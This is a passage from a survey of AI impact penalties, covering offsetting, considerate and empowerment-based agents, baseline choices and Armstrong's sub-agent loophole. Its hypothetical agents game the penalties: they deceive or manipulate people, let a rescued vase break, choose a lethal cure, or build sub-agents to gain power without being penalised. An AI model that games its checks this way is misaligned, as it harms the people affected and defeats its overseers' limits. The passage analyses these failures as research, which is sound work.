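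An agent that gives more weight to others' interests can interfere more. In another example, three agents are walking to an exit, and the second loses 20 whenever anybody crosses her garden. If the first agent gives her interests no weight, it crosses the garden. At a weight of 1, it walks around. At a weight of 10, it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence that forces the third agent to take the long way. This is clinginess on somebody else's behalf, since the first agent restrains the third to spare the second.

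An agent of this kind would avoid threatening the vase's owner if the threat lowered her expected reward. It has much less reason to avoid lying to her. If she never finds out that the table was sound, the lie lowers her expected reward no more than a request would have. The formula even rewards the agent for a lie that makes her better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggested a variant that replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, so that the agent gains nothing by improving on the starting state $s_0$. This removes the incentive for benevolent manipulation, but it still does not penalize harmless deception.

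The method also requires someone to decide whose interests count and how much. Different people's rewards may be on different scales, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not claim that the coefficients solve the old problem of comparing them. They left open how an agent would learn a realistic set of functions $V$, and they assumed that everyone else follows a fixed policy. If an agent can change what people want, it can raise $V$ by making them easier to satisfy, which is the same difficulty that arose with Bob.

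### Charging for harm through what people believe

False beliefs may prevent a person from getting what she wants, even if she is as free to act as before. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extended the considerate agent to cover this problem. An epistemic side effect is a change in what someone knows or believes that the agent's objective does not mention. For example, if somebody eats the chocolate cake in the fridge while you are out, you still wrongly expect to have it after dinner. In a talk of the same name, McIlraith (2023) argued that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because people cannot inspect a belief the way they can see and respond to a broken vase.

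Klassen and colleagues replace $V(s')$ in the formula with $V(h,s')$, where $h$ is everything the person has observed. Her observations matter because they determine whether she opens a cupboard, while the state determines what happens if she does. They tested this with a robot that cooked a meal and a person who used the kitchen afterwards. She had not watched the robot and couldn't see into closed cupboards. They compared a robot using their method with one that considered only its own task and one that considered her but assumed she could see everything. The table gives the extra burden on her.

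| Situation | Robot considers what she has seen | Robot considers only its task | Robot assumes she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: She needs the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| B: She needs the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: As A, but she checks only one cupboard | 0 | She never finishes | 0 |
| D: The floor is wet | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E: A cupboard contains expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the first three situations, the robot did not know which items she would want, so it returned everything to its original cupboard and lost 4 points by doing so. In D, it lost 2 points by walking round a "Wet Floor" sign instead of knocking it over. The robot that assumed she saw everything knocked the sign over, because a person who can see that the floor is wet doesn't need one.

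In E, the robot leaves no false belief behind. If it leaves the cupboard open, she sees food and correctly believes it is there, but she can't tell that it has expired, so she eats it and gets sick. The robot that considers her observations closes the door. This is better for her than leaving it open, but it protects her by keeping her ignorant. The robot that hid the old jars from their owner did the same. By Hart and Honoré's standard, telling her about the date would have left her with an informed choice, but this robot had no action for that. Even if it had, nothing in the formula would have made it prefer telling her if closing the door took less effort and left her equally well off.

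Klassen and colleagues acknowledged that their method penalises a false belief only if it leads to a worse result for the person. A separate penalty for false beliefs would require a model of what the person believes, and it would need exceptions, since most people don't object to stories about the tooth fairy. A penalty for withholding truths would need many more exceptions, because no one wants to know everything a robot knows. The designer would have to decide which truths people are entitled to, as the law does when it imposes a duty to disclose.

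In these tests the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand. An earlier workshop paper by the same three researchers, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, suggested that a robot could estimate these policies. It would sample goals the person might have, work out by reinforcement learning how she would pursue each one using only her own observations, and calculate how well she would do. The method assumes that she acts as a good reinforcement learner would, which is not true of the person in C, who gives up after one cupboard.

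### Preserving a person's control

Another way to avoid guessing what people want is to protect their ability to get whatever it is. Empowerment is a measure of how much control someone's actions give her over what happens:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

$A$ is what she does over the next few steps, $S'$ is the state that results, and $I$, their mutual information, measures in bits how much her actions reveal about that state. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. In a world without chance events, $\mathcal{E}(s)$ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can bring about. If she can arrange her kitchen in eight ways, her empowerment is 3 bits. If the robot locks her out and she can no longer affect anything, her empowerment is 0.

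*AvE* (Du et al., 2020) rewarded an AI assistant for increasing an estimate of a person's empowerment. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that this sometimes worked better than inferring the person's goal and helping with it. Such an assistant does not have to decide which of Bob's preferences are authentic, and it has a reason not to lock the vase's owner out of the room, even if she might break something.

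Empowerment covers confinement better than subtler kinds of manipulation. In the gunpoint case, if the owner would be shot for refusing, she loses all the futures that would have followed a refusal, so her empowerment falls over a long enough period. Blackmail may not reduce it at all. If the robot threatens to publish her letters, she can still bring about as many different states as before, and the formula doesn't account for how much she would hate some of them. A lie about where the sushi is may not reduce her empowerment either, because she can still reach every cupboard.

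The designer has to choose whose control counts, over what period, and which differences between states matter. The designer also has to assume that more control is better for people, but people don't always think so. When Alice told her assistant to refuse her future orders for fast food, she was asking it to remove one of her options, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to ignore that request.

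## How does offsetting in advance differ from offsetting afterwards?

Turner named two kinds of offsetting in his list of requirements for impact penalties. In ex post offsetting, the agent takes a further action that cancels an earlier effect and so lowers the penalty. In ex ante offsetting, the agent first builds a device, or starts a chain of events, that will cancel the effect without any further action on its part. Alice made a similar arrangement when she told her assistant to refuse her future orders for fast food, so that those orders would have no effect.

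Offsetting can be useful, as when an agent closes a door it had to open, but it does harm when the agent cancels the result people wanted.

### The vase that goes back on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to test for offsetting afterwards. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. It has 20 steps, and moving does not reduce its reward. The agent should take the vase off and then leave it alone.

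An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, where 1 means that it behaved as intended and 0 means that the vase broke. Agents with the initial inaction baseline and the usual form of relative reachability scored 0. They took the vase off the conveyor belt, collected the reward, put the vase back and let it break. As in the sushi test, the researchers had tuned the penalty weight, so a poor choice of weight doesn't explain the result.

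An example with a reachability discount of 0.9 illustrates the incentive (the experiments used 0.99 and 1). If the agent had done nothing, the vase would now be in pieces, so the broken-vase state has a reachability of 1 from the baseline. In the actual world, the vase stands safely beside the belt, and the agent would need three steps to reach the broken-vase state. Its reachability is therefore $0.9^3 = 0.729$, a loss of 0.271.

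The agent is penalized for this loss again at every step. If 15 steps remain and it leaves the vase alone, the penalties add up to 15 × 0.271, or about 4.1. If it puts the vase back on the belt, the penalties are 0.271, 0.19 and 0.1 as the vase approaches the end, then zero, for a total of about 0.56. The agent already has its reward, so it gains by letting the vase break. The formula counts a broken vase as an option like any other, so in effect it penalizes the rescue for making the vase harder to break.

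This also explains why some versions of the measure passed the test. With a discount of 1, reachability depends only on whether the agent can reach a state at all. The agent can always break a vase, so rescuing one causes no loss of reachability and leaves nothing to offset. But this helps only if the measure penalizes losses alone. The rescue makes every state with a whole vase reachable again, and a measure that penalizes all change also penalizes this gain. All such measures led to offsetting with the initial inaction baseline.

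The stepwise baseline removed the problem for every measure in the experiment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gets no penalty for doing nothing. Putting the vase back is penalized because the vase breaks in the inaction rollout that follows this action but survives in the one that follows doing nothing. Putting it back also doesn't reduce the penalty for the earlier rescue, because the stepwise penalty is calculated separately for each action and is never negative.

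Krakovna later became less enthusiastic about this test. She told AXRP that in her first version, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back, collecting the reward each time. She stopped this with what she called a hack, which places a returned vase ahead of the agent on the belt, where the agent can never catch up with it. She came to think that the reward function was at fault, because it rewarded the agent for rescuing the vase and not for the vase being whole. If the agent got a reward at every step while the vase was whole, it would lose reward by breaking it. On this view, the reward function should prevent bad offsetting, though the designer has to put more work into specifying the task.

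Such a reward can outweigh the incentive but doesn't remove it. Suppose a whole vase earns 1 per step and the penalty has weight $\beta$. In the example above, the agent nets $1 - 0.271\beta$ per step, which is positive only if $\beta$ is below about 3.7. It would do better by leaving the vase one step from breaking, where it nets $1 - 0.1\beta$. So even an agent that keeps the vase whole has a reason to put it at the edge of a table.

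### One button

Turner's example of offsetting in advance uses the same belt. The agent only has to press a button on a device. The device saves the vase, which earns the agent its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt.

The following schedule, which is an illustration and not Turner's, shows how each penalty treats the device. By default, the vase breaks at step 3. The agent has three plans:

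- It lifts the vase off at step 1 and leaves it there.
- It lifts the vase off at step 1 and returns it at step 6, so that it breaks at step 8.
- It presses the button at step 1. The machine lifts the vase off at step 2 and returns it at step 6, so that it breaks at step 8.

The deviation is 1 if the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. The episode again ends at step 20. The last column uses the weighted average over the whole future, with a discount of 0.9.

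| Plan | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise, no rollouts | Stepwise, rollouts compared at step 20 | Stepwise, rollouts averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the vase by hand | 18 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Save it and return it by hand | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1.62 |
| Press the button | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent is penalised 1 for every step at which the vase is whole but would have been broken. Those are steps 3 to 20 if the vase survives, but only steps 3 to 7 if the agent or the machine puts it back. This baseline already rewards the agent for undoing its work, so the machine gives the agent no extra advantage.

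The stepwise baseline without rollouts penalizes none of the breakages here, just as it missed the vase dropped from a high-rise, because each breakage happens two steps after the action that leads to it. An agent would get an immediate penalty of 1 for smashing the rescued vase itself, but it gets no penalty for letting the belt break it.

When the penalty compares only the ends of the rollouts, the agent that works by hand is penalized twice. When it lifts the vase, the forecast is that the vase ends up whole if it acts and broken if it doesn't. When it returns the vase, the forecast is that the vase ends up broken if it acts and whole if it doesn't. The agent with the machine acts only once, by pressing the button. The vase ends up broken whether or not it does so, so there is no penalty for the press. There is also no penalty for the rest of the episode, when the agent does nothing.

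The comparison that stops the agent from returning the vase by hand therefore gives using the machine the lowest penalty, lower even than saving the vase for good. With a reward of 50 and a penalty weight of 10, the agent scores 40 for saving the vase for good, 30 for saving it and then undoing the rescue itself, and 50 for pressing the button.

Averaging the rollouts partly captures this, because it counts the steps in between. The press leads to a difference that starts two steps later and ends after seven, with a weight of $0.9^2 - 0.9^7$, or about 0.33. A faster machine would reduce the penalty. If the vase broke at step 4 instead of step 8, the penalty would be $0.9^2 - 0.9^3$, or about 0.08, so the agent has a reason to keep the rescue as short as the reward allows.

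Turner's first formal version of attainable utility preservation had another safeguard against effects that fade. For each action, it takes the larger of an immediate penalty and a long-term one. This probably wouldn't penalise pressing the button much either. Just after the press, the machine has hardly moved, and an agent that hasn't pressed the button can still do so at the next step, so the agent could achieve almost the same things whether or not it has pressed it. More generally, Turner wrote that a penalty that permits unlimited offsetting in advance has essentially all the drawbacks of offsetting afterwards, with only "extra paperwork" in the way.

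### A person in place of the machine

The agent doesn't need a machine if a person will do the same job. Suppose at step 1 the agent asks the resident to put the vase back on the belt if she finds it anywhere else, and at step 2 it lifts the vase off the belt. She will do as it asked with probability $p$.

When rollouts are compared at the end, the request adds no penalty, because the vase would still stay on the belt and break at step 3 if the agent did nothing more. This assumes that the deviation measure doesn't record what the resident has heard. Lifting the vase after the request adds a penalty of $1-p$, the probability that the vase is still whole at the end. If the agent lifts the vase first and asks her afterwards, the penalty is 1 for lifting and $p$ for asking. With $p = 0.9$, the total penalty is 0.1 if the agent asks first and 1.9 if it lifts first, although the resident is equally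 likely to put the vase back in either case.

Here the offset is itself a human-mediated effect, and the agent gains by making the resident more reliable. This agent gets a person to cancel an effect, whereas an agent that scapegoats gets a person to produce one. If it raises $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 before it touches the vase, its penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Persuading her adds no penalty as long as there is no rescued vase for her to return, and a bribe or a threat would work as well as a polite reminder.

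An agent can also offset people's reactions. Turner considered an agent that has a good plan for its task but expects people's reactions to the plan to increase its penalty. The agent can carry out the plan and accept the larger penalty, or it can first take steps to reduce the reaction.

The kitchen robot's fault light is such a step if the robot switches it on early enough. In the earlier example, tidying reduced the chance that the resident would call a technician from 0.9 to 0, which added 0.9 to the robot's penalty under the stepwise baseline with rollouts. Suppose the robot switches on the light before it starts, and she then calls with probability 0.9 however tidy the kitchen is. Switching on the light adds no penalty, because she would have called with the same probability if the robot had stayed idle. Tidying no longer affects the call, so this part of the penalty falls to 0, which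 gives the robot an incentive to deceive her in advance. If the robot waits until it has finished, switching on the light raises the chance of a call from 0 to 0.9, which increases the total to 1.8 and so discourages the deception.

### The lethal cure

Some people suggested to Turner another example of offsetting in advance. An agent gives a patient a cancer cure that also kills her at the moment she would have died anyway. The agent has completed its task because the patient no longer has cancer, but she lives no longer than she would have without the cure.

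The lethal cure is harder for a penalty to detect than the button. With the machine, there is still a period when the vase is whole but would have been broken, and an averaged rollout counts that period. But the patient is never alive in one forecast and dead in the other, so a penalty can count only the missing tumour and whatever she does differently while she feels better. An ordinary cure incurs a larger penalty because it also adds years of life and everything she does in them. If the reward depends only on the tumour, the penalty makes the lethal drug the better choice for the agent.

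Turner was not sure that the example belonged under offsetting. He thought the question was confused, because an action's consequences don't seem to separate cleanly, and he didn't believe a penalty should try to separate them. The difficulty is clearest if a single molecule both shrinks the tumour and eventually stops the heart. No part of that drug is there to cancel the rest, so calling one consequence "the effect" and another "the offset" already assumes a view of what the drug was for.

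But the lethal cure resembles the button machine in every way that matters to the patient. We can also see what is wrong without dividing up the consequences. Suppose the agent has two drugs that remove the tumour equally well, and it chooses the lethal one only because of the penalty. The penalty has then made the outcome worse, whatever we call the death. If the lethal drug is the only one available, the agent may be making a poor choice, but it isn't offsetting anything. This test depends on how the penalty changes the agent's choice, so applying it requires knowing which other drugs the agent could have used.

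### The self-driving car

A designer might stop the machine by penalizing the agent for each of the machine's movements as if the agent had made it. The press in the example above would then incur a penalty of 2 (1 for lifting the vase and 1 for returning it), the same as doing both by hand.

Turner doubted that this was acceptable. An agent could hardly build a self-driving car to take Bob to work if it were penalized separately for everything the car did. A car constantly cancels its own movements. If it drives ten kilometres to the office and ten back, a penalty on each movement counts twenty kilometres of change, even though the car ends up back in the driveway. The agent would incur too large a penalty for building almost any device that does several things in a row.

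So banning all offsetting in advance would forbid ordinary machines, but allowing all of it would let the agent put the vase back on the belt. Turner suggested that designers might instead limit the total amount of offsetting to some safe level. He gave no formula, and noted that how bad the offsets are seems to depend on the impact measure.

Limiting the number or size of the cancelled movements would not work well, because the car cancels far more movement than the vase machine. Any limit loose enough for the car would also permit the machine. Limiting changes in what the agent can achieve might work better, since steering left and then right again hardly changes this. But it would do little to protect the vase if the agent's other goals rarely involve vases. Turner suspected that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable offsets depends on human values, but hoped there might be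 a way around this.

Later in 2018 he suspected that intent verification was the simple boundary between undesirable offsetting and ordinary planning. This check adds a prohibitive penalty to any action that doesn't make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Steering the car right again passes the check because it still brings Bob closer to work. A mechanical arm that returns the vase doesn't help with the rescue, so an agent that has to build the machine piece by piece would be penalized for attaching that arm.

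The check depends on how finely the designer divides the agent's conduct into actions. Turner saw that if one action could be as large as "go to the store and buy food", an agent might pass the check with a plan that also contained an offset. Pressing the button is such an action. It passes because it makes a rescue more attainable, but it also leads to the return of the vase. The lethal pill passes for the same reason. For these cases, Turner proposed considering only actions that are best, or nearly best, for the main goal, and having the agent follow the resulting plan until it becomes too impactful. This helps when the offset interferes with the task, but not when both drugs remove the tumour equally well, because both are then best for the goal.

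A request to a person can also pass the check. If the resident won't let the robot touch the vase unless it agrees that she may put it back later, the agreement makes the rescue possible, so the request passes. The same request would fail if the robot needed no permission.

### An agent that builds another agent

Stuart Armstrong described a related escape in a series of blog posts in early 2020. The agent sets up a second agent in advance, which doesn't have to restore anything in the world as long as it keeps the values in the penalty formula where they would have been. Armstrong mainly criticized attainable utility preservation, which penalizes any difference between $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ and $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, the agent's own prospects on an auxiliary goal $R_i$ after acting and after doing nothing for one step. The formula doesn't count what another agent could do. If agent $A$ can build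 a powerful sub-agent without changing its own prospects on the auxiliary goals, the penalty is zero.

Armstrong's first example, in a post titled *Appendix*, takes place in a long corridor with a blue button at the far end. A robot on the blue button earns the reward. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, glowing squares that let any robot that reaches one teleport wherever it likes from then on. Reaching a teleporter stands for becoming very powerful, and the penalty should keep $A$ away from them. The penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, reaching a red button that only a teleporting robot can get to. How well $A$ could achieve that goal depends on its distance from a teleporter, so it is penalised for moving closer or further away. At the start, a teleporter is two moves away. With a heavy enough penalty, $A$ zigzags along the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter,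 and reaches the blue button without gaining any power.

So far the penalty has worked. Armstrong then puts the parts for a second robot, a sub-agent, within $A$'s reach. $A$ assembles it without coming any closer to a teleporter, so it incurs no penalty. $A$ then does nothing forever, which is never penalised under the stepwise baseline. The sub-agent walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. $A$ prefers this plan if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the sub-agent. A reader asked why $A$ should get a reward for something that another robot does. Armstrong answered that if $A$ has to be on the button itself, the sub-agent can carry it there.

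Building such a helper could incur a penalty, because $A$ could also use it to pursue the auxiliary goals. Armstrong's fuller account, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows how $A$ can avoid this penalty through the sub-agent's program. In the simplest case, $A$ programs the sub-agent to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever $A$ wanted. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is calculated as if $A$ starts pursuing $R_i$ at once. While the sub-agent stands still, $A$'s best course is to walk to the red button itself, as if it had built nothing, so the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero. $A$ never walks to the red button, and after two turns the sub-agent is unrestrained.

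In more complicated worlds, the sub-agent's program has to respond to what $A$ does. If $A$ starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, the sub-agent helps or hinders it just enough to keep $Q_{R_i}$ at its old value. Otherwise, the sub-agent can act freely. Armstrong concluded more generally that a penalty that depends on what an agent could do later can fail if the agent can restrict its own later actions. For example, a robot that permanently disabled its ability to turn could walk straight past the red button without being penalized for having come near it.

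Longer rollouts, in which $A$ does nothing for a while before it pursues the auxiliary goal, give some protection. $A$ also does nothing in the actual world, so the sub-agent can't tell a rollout from the actual world and has to keep preserving $A$'s prospects on the auxiliary goals. The sub-agent remains free in every other respect.

### Does the initial inaction baseline do better?

Under the initial inaction baseline, $A$ can't avoid the penalty by standing still, because it is still compared with a world in which it never acted. Armstrong tested this case in another gridworld, where the red button is eight moves from $A$'s starting square and $A$ is penalised whenever it comes closer than that. To reach the blue button without a penalty, $A$ must follow a winding corridor for 28 turns. A sub-agent can go past the red button and reach the blue one in nine turns. With a discount factor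 of 0.9, a reward of 1 after 28 turns is worth about 0.05 at the start. If building the sub-agent takes five turns, the reward arrives after 14 turns and is worth about 0.23.

The sub-agent does face one restriction here, which is that it may pass beside the red button but not step on it. If it were going to step on the button, $A$ could achieve the auxiliary goal simply by waiting, so $A$'s prospects would rise and $A$ would incur the penalty. The penalty was meant to keep $A$ from gaining the ability to do certain things, but it now only keeps the sub-agent from doing them.

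A penalty on lost abilities is harder to evade with a sub-agent. Armstrong considered a world in which $A$ has to give its own legs to the sub-agent and can then no longer reach the red button. $A$ is penalised for this loss unless the sub-agent will obey its orders, in which case $A$ has kept the ability. *Subagents and impact measures*, a companion post with summary tables, concludes that sub-agents let an agent become stronger than such a penalty permits but not weaker. Armstrong therefore thought that his argument damaged the spirit of attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit an agent's power, much more than that of relative reachability, which tries to preserve its options. He found that a sub-agent could neutralise both penalties when they used the stepwise baseline.

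A designer could try to add the sub-agent's abilities to the penalty, but would first have to define a sub-agent. In Armstrong's counterexample, $A$ sets a boulder rolling along the corridor towards the blue button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn as it passed the red button. But a robot with a fixed program can't turn there either, because its program rules that out just as momentum does for the boulder.

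Armstrong worked out these results by hand, in small worlds he had designed. With many auxiliary goals, a sub-agent would have to satisfy many conditions at once. He argued that a capable agent would have many more ways to do this, and that it needs only to reduce its penalty, since any useful work would incur some penalty anyway. His argument is plausible for a very capable agent, but it doesn't show how difficult such a sub-agent would be to write outside a gridworld.

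### Turner's repair and the reply

In a comment on the teleporter example, Turner agreed that the agent had made the formal measure of its power diverge from its actual power, and called this the main open problem in impact measurement. He considered the divergence a design flaw rather than evidence that the penalty needed information about human values.

His repair, later in the same month as Armstrong's fuller account, was to replace the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal $R$. An agent wants power so that it can do better at $R$, and it can't become better at $R$ while its measured ability at $R$ stays the same. Turner also decided to penalize only increases in ability, and he changed the scaling. The penalty became

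$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\; 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$V_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent could expect from state $s$ onward. State $s_a$ follows if the agent takes action $a$, $s_\varnothing$ follows if it does nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight. The denominator is what the agent would lose by idling for one step. If the denominator is zero, the agent does nothing.

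Armstrong replied with a sub-agent that has a different delay. Suppose that building it takes $N$ turns and is close to the best way of pursuing $R$. $A$ programs it to hold $A$ back for one turn if $A$ finishes on time, and to start work at once if $A$ finishes a turn late. In both cases it starts maximising $R$ at the same moment. At every stage of construction, $A$ can therefore expect as much reward after a turn's pause as after a turn's work, so the numerator is zero. Once the sub-agent is running, $A$ does nothing and never pays again. (Building the sub-agent must not be exactly the best plan. Idling for a turn would then cost nothing, the denominator would be zero and Turner's rule would keep $A$ idle.)

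Turner credited another reader, Ofer, with raising this problem and largely accepted it. He wondered whether some design would give an agent no reason to restrict itself in this way. Earlier objections to his measure had turned out to be fixable faults, and he expected the same here, though he admitted that no other improvement had solved this problem. Separately, a reader objected that a penalty based only on the agent's own goal can't prevent ordinary side effects, even in principle. If the goal doesn't involve vases, breaking one doesn't make the agent any better at achieving it. The reader also pointed out that Turner had tried the new version only in the off-switch gridworld.

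The sub-agent could also be a person. In a discussion of Armstrong's account, one participant observed that the formula doesn't distinguish between people and sub-agents. This qualifies Turner's claim that attainable utility preservation gives an agent no reason to use scapegoats. An agent is penalized for what people do on its behalf only if their actions change what the agent could achieve. It could persuade someone to carry out its plan after a delay, and then do nothing.

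A person is less dependable than a robot with a fixed program. She may start early, change her mind, or obey a later order she was supposed to ignore, and each possibility can alter the agent's measured prospects. The agent could reduce its expected penalty by making her more predictable before she begins, as it could with the resident who agreed to put the vase back.

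## Which effects of its work should an agent undo, and which should it leave alone?

An agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then gets someone to put it back cancels the result that people wanted. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues listed offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own work, among the bad behaviors that a penalty can encourage. However, much ordinary work has effects that should be undone, and in 2020 the same group published an example in which people want the agent to offset.

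### The door and the nuclear plant

An agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase, so the agent should close the door behind it. Krakovna and colleagues showed that the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to do so, even with inaction rollouts.

Suppose a broken vase adds 1 to the penalty. When the agent opens the door, the penalty compares a forecast in which it opens the door and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing at all. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty is 1, even if the agent is about to close the door. At the next step the door is already open, so the vase will break if the agent does nothing. It will also break if the agent walks on to the shop, so walking on adds no penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, and a measure that counts every change from the forecast for doing nothing would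 add another 1 for that. A measure that counts only losses would add nothing, but it wouldn't remove the first penalty either. Since closing the door takes time, the agent leaves it open.

Krakovna's blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), published under her forum name, Vika, gives a driving example of the problem. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps its speed if the agent does nothing, and it will hit a pedestrian who is crossing at a red light further on. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the collision is the default, so braking would count as the deviation. In a comment on the post, Armstrong called the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent. The penalty gives the same accident heavy weight before the agent accelerates and none afterwards.

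Filan's test cases include a larger version, which the researcher Adam Gleave suggested. A system has built most of a nuclear power plant, which will soon start running and will release dangerous radiation unless the system adds the safety features. Under the stepwise baseline, the release is already the default, so the system gains nothing by preventing it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex set of test worlds for side effects, warned that this baseline "may predispose agents to inaction precisely when safety demands that they act".

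A system that plans the whole job can sometimes avoid the problem by doing its work in the right order. Suppose the measure counts every change, and a radiation release counts for 10. If the system builds the reactor first and the safety features second, each step adds a penalty of 10, for a total of 20. If it builds only the reactor, the penalty is 10. If it builds the safety features first, no step ever makes a release the default, so there is no penalty for radiation. Favoring this order makes some sense, because people might switch the system off halfway through. But a system can't close a door before opening it, and it may discover a danger only after creating it.

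The initial inaction baseline handles both cases. In the world where the agent never acted, the vase is whole and there is no radiation. The agent is therefore penalized for any damage it fails to prevent, so it closes the door and adds the safety features.

### The pink car and the death rate

The same baseline fails when people wanted the difference between the actual world and the one where the agent never acted. Suppose the agent's task is to paint a car pink, as in Arbital's example. In Filan's version, the owner will see the car, exclaim that it is pink and post the news online, which changes many computers and minds in ways that are hard to reverse. If the agent had never acted, she would believe that her car was its old colour, so the agent can bring the actual world closer to the baseline by tricking her into not noticing the new colour.

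The table compares this case with the door. Only the vase and the owner's knowledge count, each for 1. The comparison with the initial inaction baseline happens once, at the end of the day, and the measure counts every change.

| What the agent does | Initial inaction | Stepwise, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door and leaves it open | 1 | 1 |
| Opens the door and closes it again | 0 | 2 |
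| Paints the car and lets the owner notice | 1 | 1 |
| Paints the car and tricks the owner | 0 | 2 |

The numbers are the same for the car and the door. In both cases, the initial inaction baseline rewards the agent for undoing the effect, and the stepwise baseline discourages it. An agent would therefore need another source of information to learn that a broken vase is a nuisance and that an owner knowing the colour of her car is not.

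In Arbital's other, worse example, an AGI cures cancer, and its measure of impact includes the number of people who die each year. Suppose that 60 million people would die in a year without the cure and 50 million die with it. The AGI is then penalized for a difference of 10 million every year, and it can remove the difference by killing 10 million people. With a stepwise baseline, the lower death rate becomes the default once the cure is in use, and the killings would count as the deviation.

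The death-rate case also depends on how the measure describes the world. If the measure recorded who died instead of how many, killing 10 million strangers would increase the difference from the baseline, since they would have lived in it. Only the deaths of the people the cure had saved would reduce the difference, so the AGI would still have a reason to kill, but it would be a reason to kill those people instead of strangers.

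### Why Krakovna changed her preference

Krakovna told AXRP that she first favoured the stepwise baseline because it passed her test with the vase on the belt, where all offsetting is bad. The door example persuaded her that the baseline removes too much offsetting. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues proposed that an agent should undo an effect unless it is part of the task's objective. Under this rule, the agent should close the door, which it opened only to get to the shop, but leave a rescued vase alone because saving the vase was the task.

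Neither baseline distinguishes effects the agent should undo from those it should leave alone, but Krakovna thought a designer could add this distinction when using the initial inaction baseline. If the baseline permits offsetting, the task reward can discourage the bad kind. With the stepwise baseline, the designer would instead have to write separate rewards for closing doors, stopping at red lights, and so on, even though the penalty was supposed to make listing side effects unnecessary.

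Her new choice also has drawbacks. She told AXRP that if an agent acts continuously, the world in which it never acted becomes less and less like the real one, and less relevant. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on it. If people moved house because of a bridge an agent built ten years ago, removing the bridge wouldn't return them to their old lives.

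Some later work has kept the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chose it because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. Those same properties let an agent walk away from an open door without penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found both baselines unsatisfactory, called offsetting an unsolved problem and asked for a new baseline.

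### Exempting what follows from the finished task

The simplest fix is to stop penalizing the agent for anything that follows from completing its task. The owner notices because her car is pink, so the agent isn't penalized for her noticing and has no reason to trick her. Lindner and colleagues described a version for tasks that consist of reaching a goal state. The designer uses a causal graph to find everything that the goal state causes, and forbids the agent to interfere with those effects. The agent can still offset its other effects. The open door isn't a consequence of being at the shop, so the agent closes it.

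The exemption also covers Arbital's self-replicating paint. A defender could argue that the paint's nanomachines spread because of its composition, not its colour, but this works only if the graph treats "the car is pink" and "the car is covered in this substance" as separate facts. The designer must therefore already have decided which features of the result people asked for.

The nuclear plant example is harder to answer. If the goal state is a running plant, the radiation from a plant without safety features is a consequence of that state, so the exemption would cover it. The causal-graph version would even forbid the agent from containing the radiation. The designer can redefine the goal as a plant that runs safely, but only if they know about the danger. Lindner and colleagues also left open how to treat tasks that have no single goal state and in which the agent earns reward bit by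 bit.

An agent could instead get an exemption only for consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Arbital suggests this as a way to separate the two kinds of pink paint without judging which consequences are good. Most methods of painting a car pink lead people to see that it is pink, but very few involve paint that eats the neighbours.

Arbital's own objection concerns an AGI that has to shut down a nuclear plant. People would want it to be unusually careful about radiation. Suppose that 70 of 100 possible ways to shut the plant down release some radiation. The release is then exempt as a typical consequence, so the penalty gives the AGI no reason to choose one of the 30 clean methods. If the penalty compares the outcome with a typical shutdown, it even penalizes the AGI for releasing less radiation than usual.

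There is also no neutral way to count methods. One designer might list "ordinary paint" and "nanomachines" as two ways of painting a car, while another lists every brand of paint separately. The repair depends on human values, even though it looks free of them, because it assumes that typical results are acceptable and needs someone to decide what makes two methods different.

### Letting the reward say what must last

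Krakovna preferred to combine the initial inaction baseline with the fix she proposed for the vase on the belt, which rewards the agent for every state in which the task remains done. She thought it reasonable to rely on the designer to specify this reward, because it is easier to specify what the task should achieve than everything the agent should avoid.

The pink car example shows how much the designer has to specify. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each day the car is pink, it has a reason not to repaint the car. But it still reduces its penalty by tricking the owner, since the car stays pink while she is deceived. To prevent this, the reward must also cover her knowing that the car is pink, her telling her friends, and any effects that follow.

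Filan pressed this point on AXRP. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, people live longer and do things with the extra years, and if it invents something like the internet, people do a great deal with it. Nobody could list all these benefits in a reward function. Filan also worried that the AI might deliver something that technically meets the request but that nobody can use. An impact penalty makes this more likely, because an unusable internet changes the world much less than a usable one. Krakovna agreed that specifying all the good consequences would be difficult, and she wasn't sure the approach was feasible. She thought it might need some information about human preferences.

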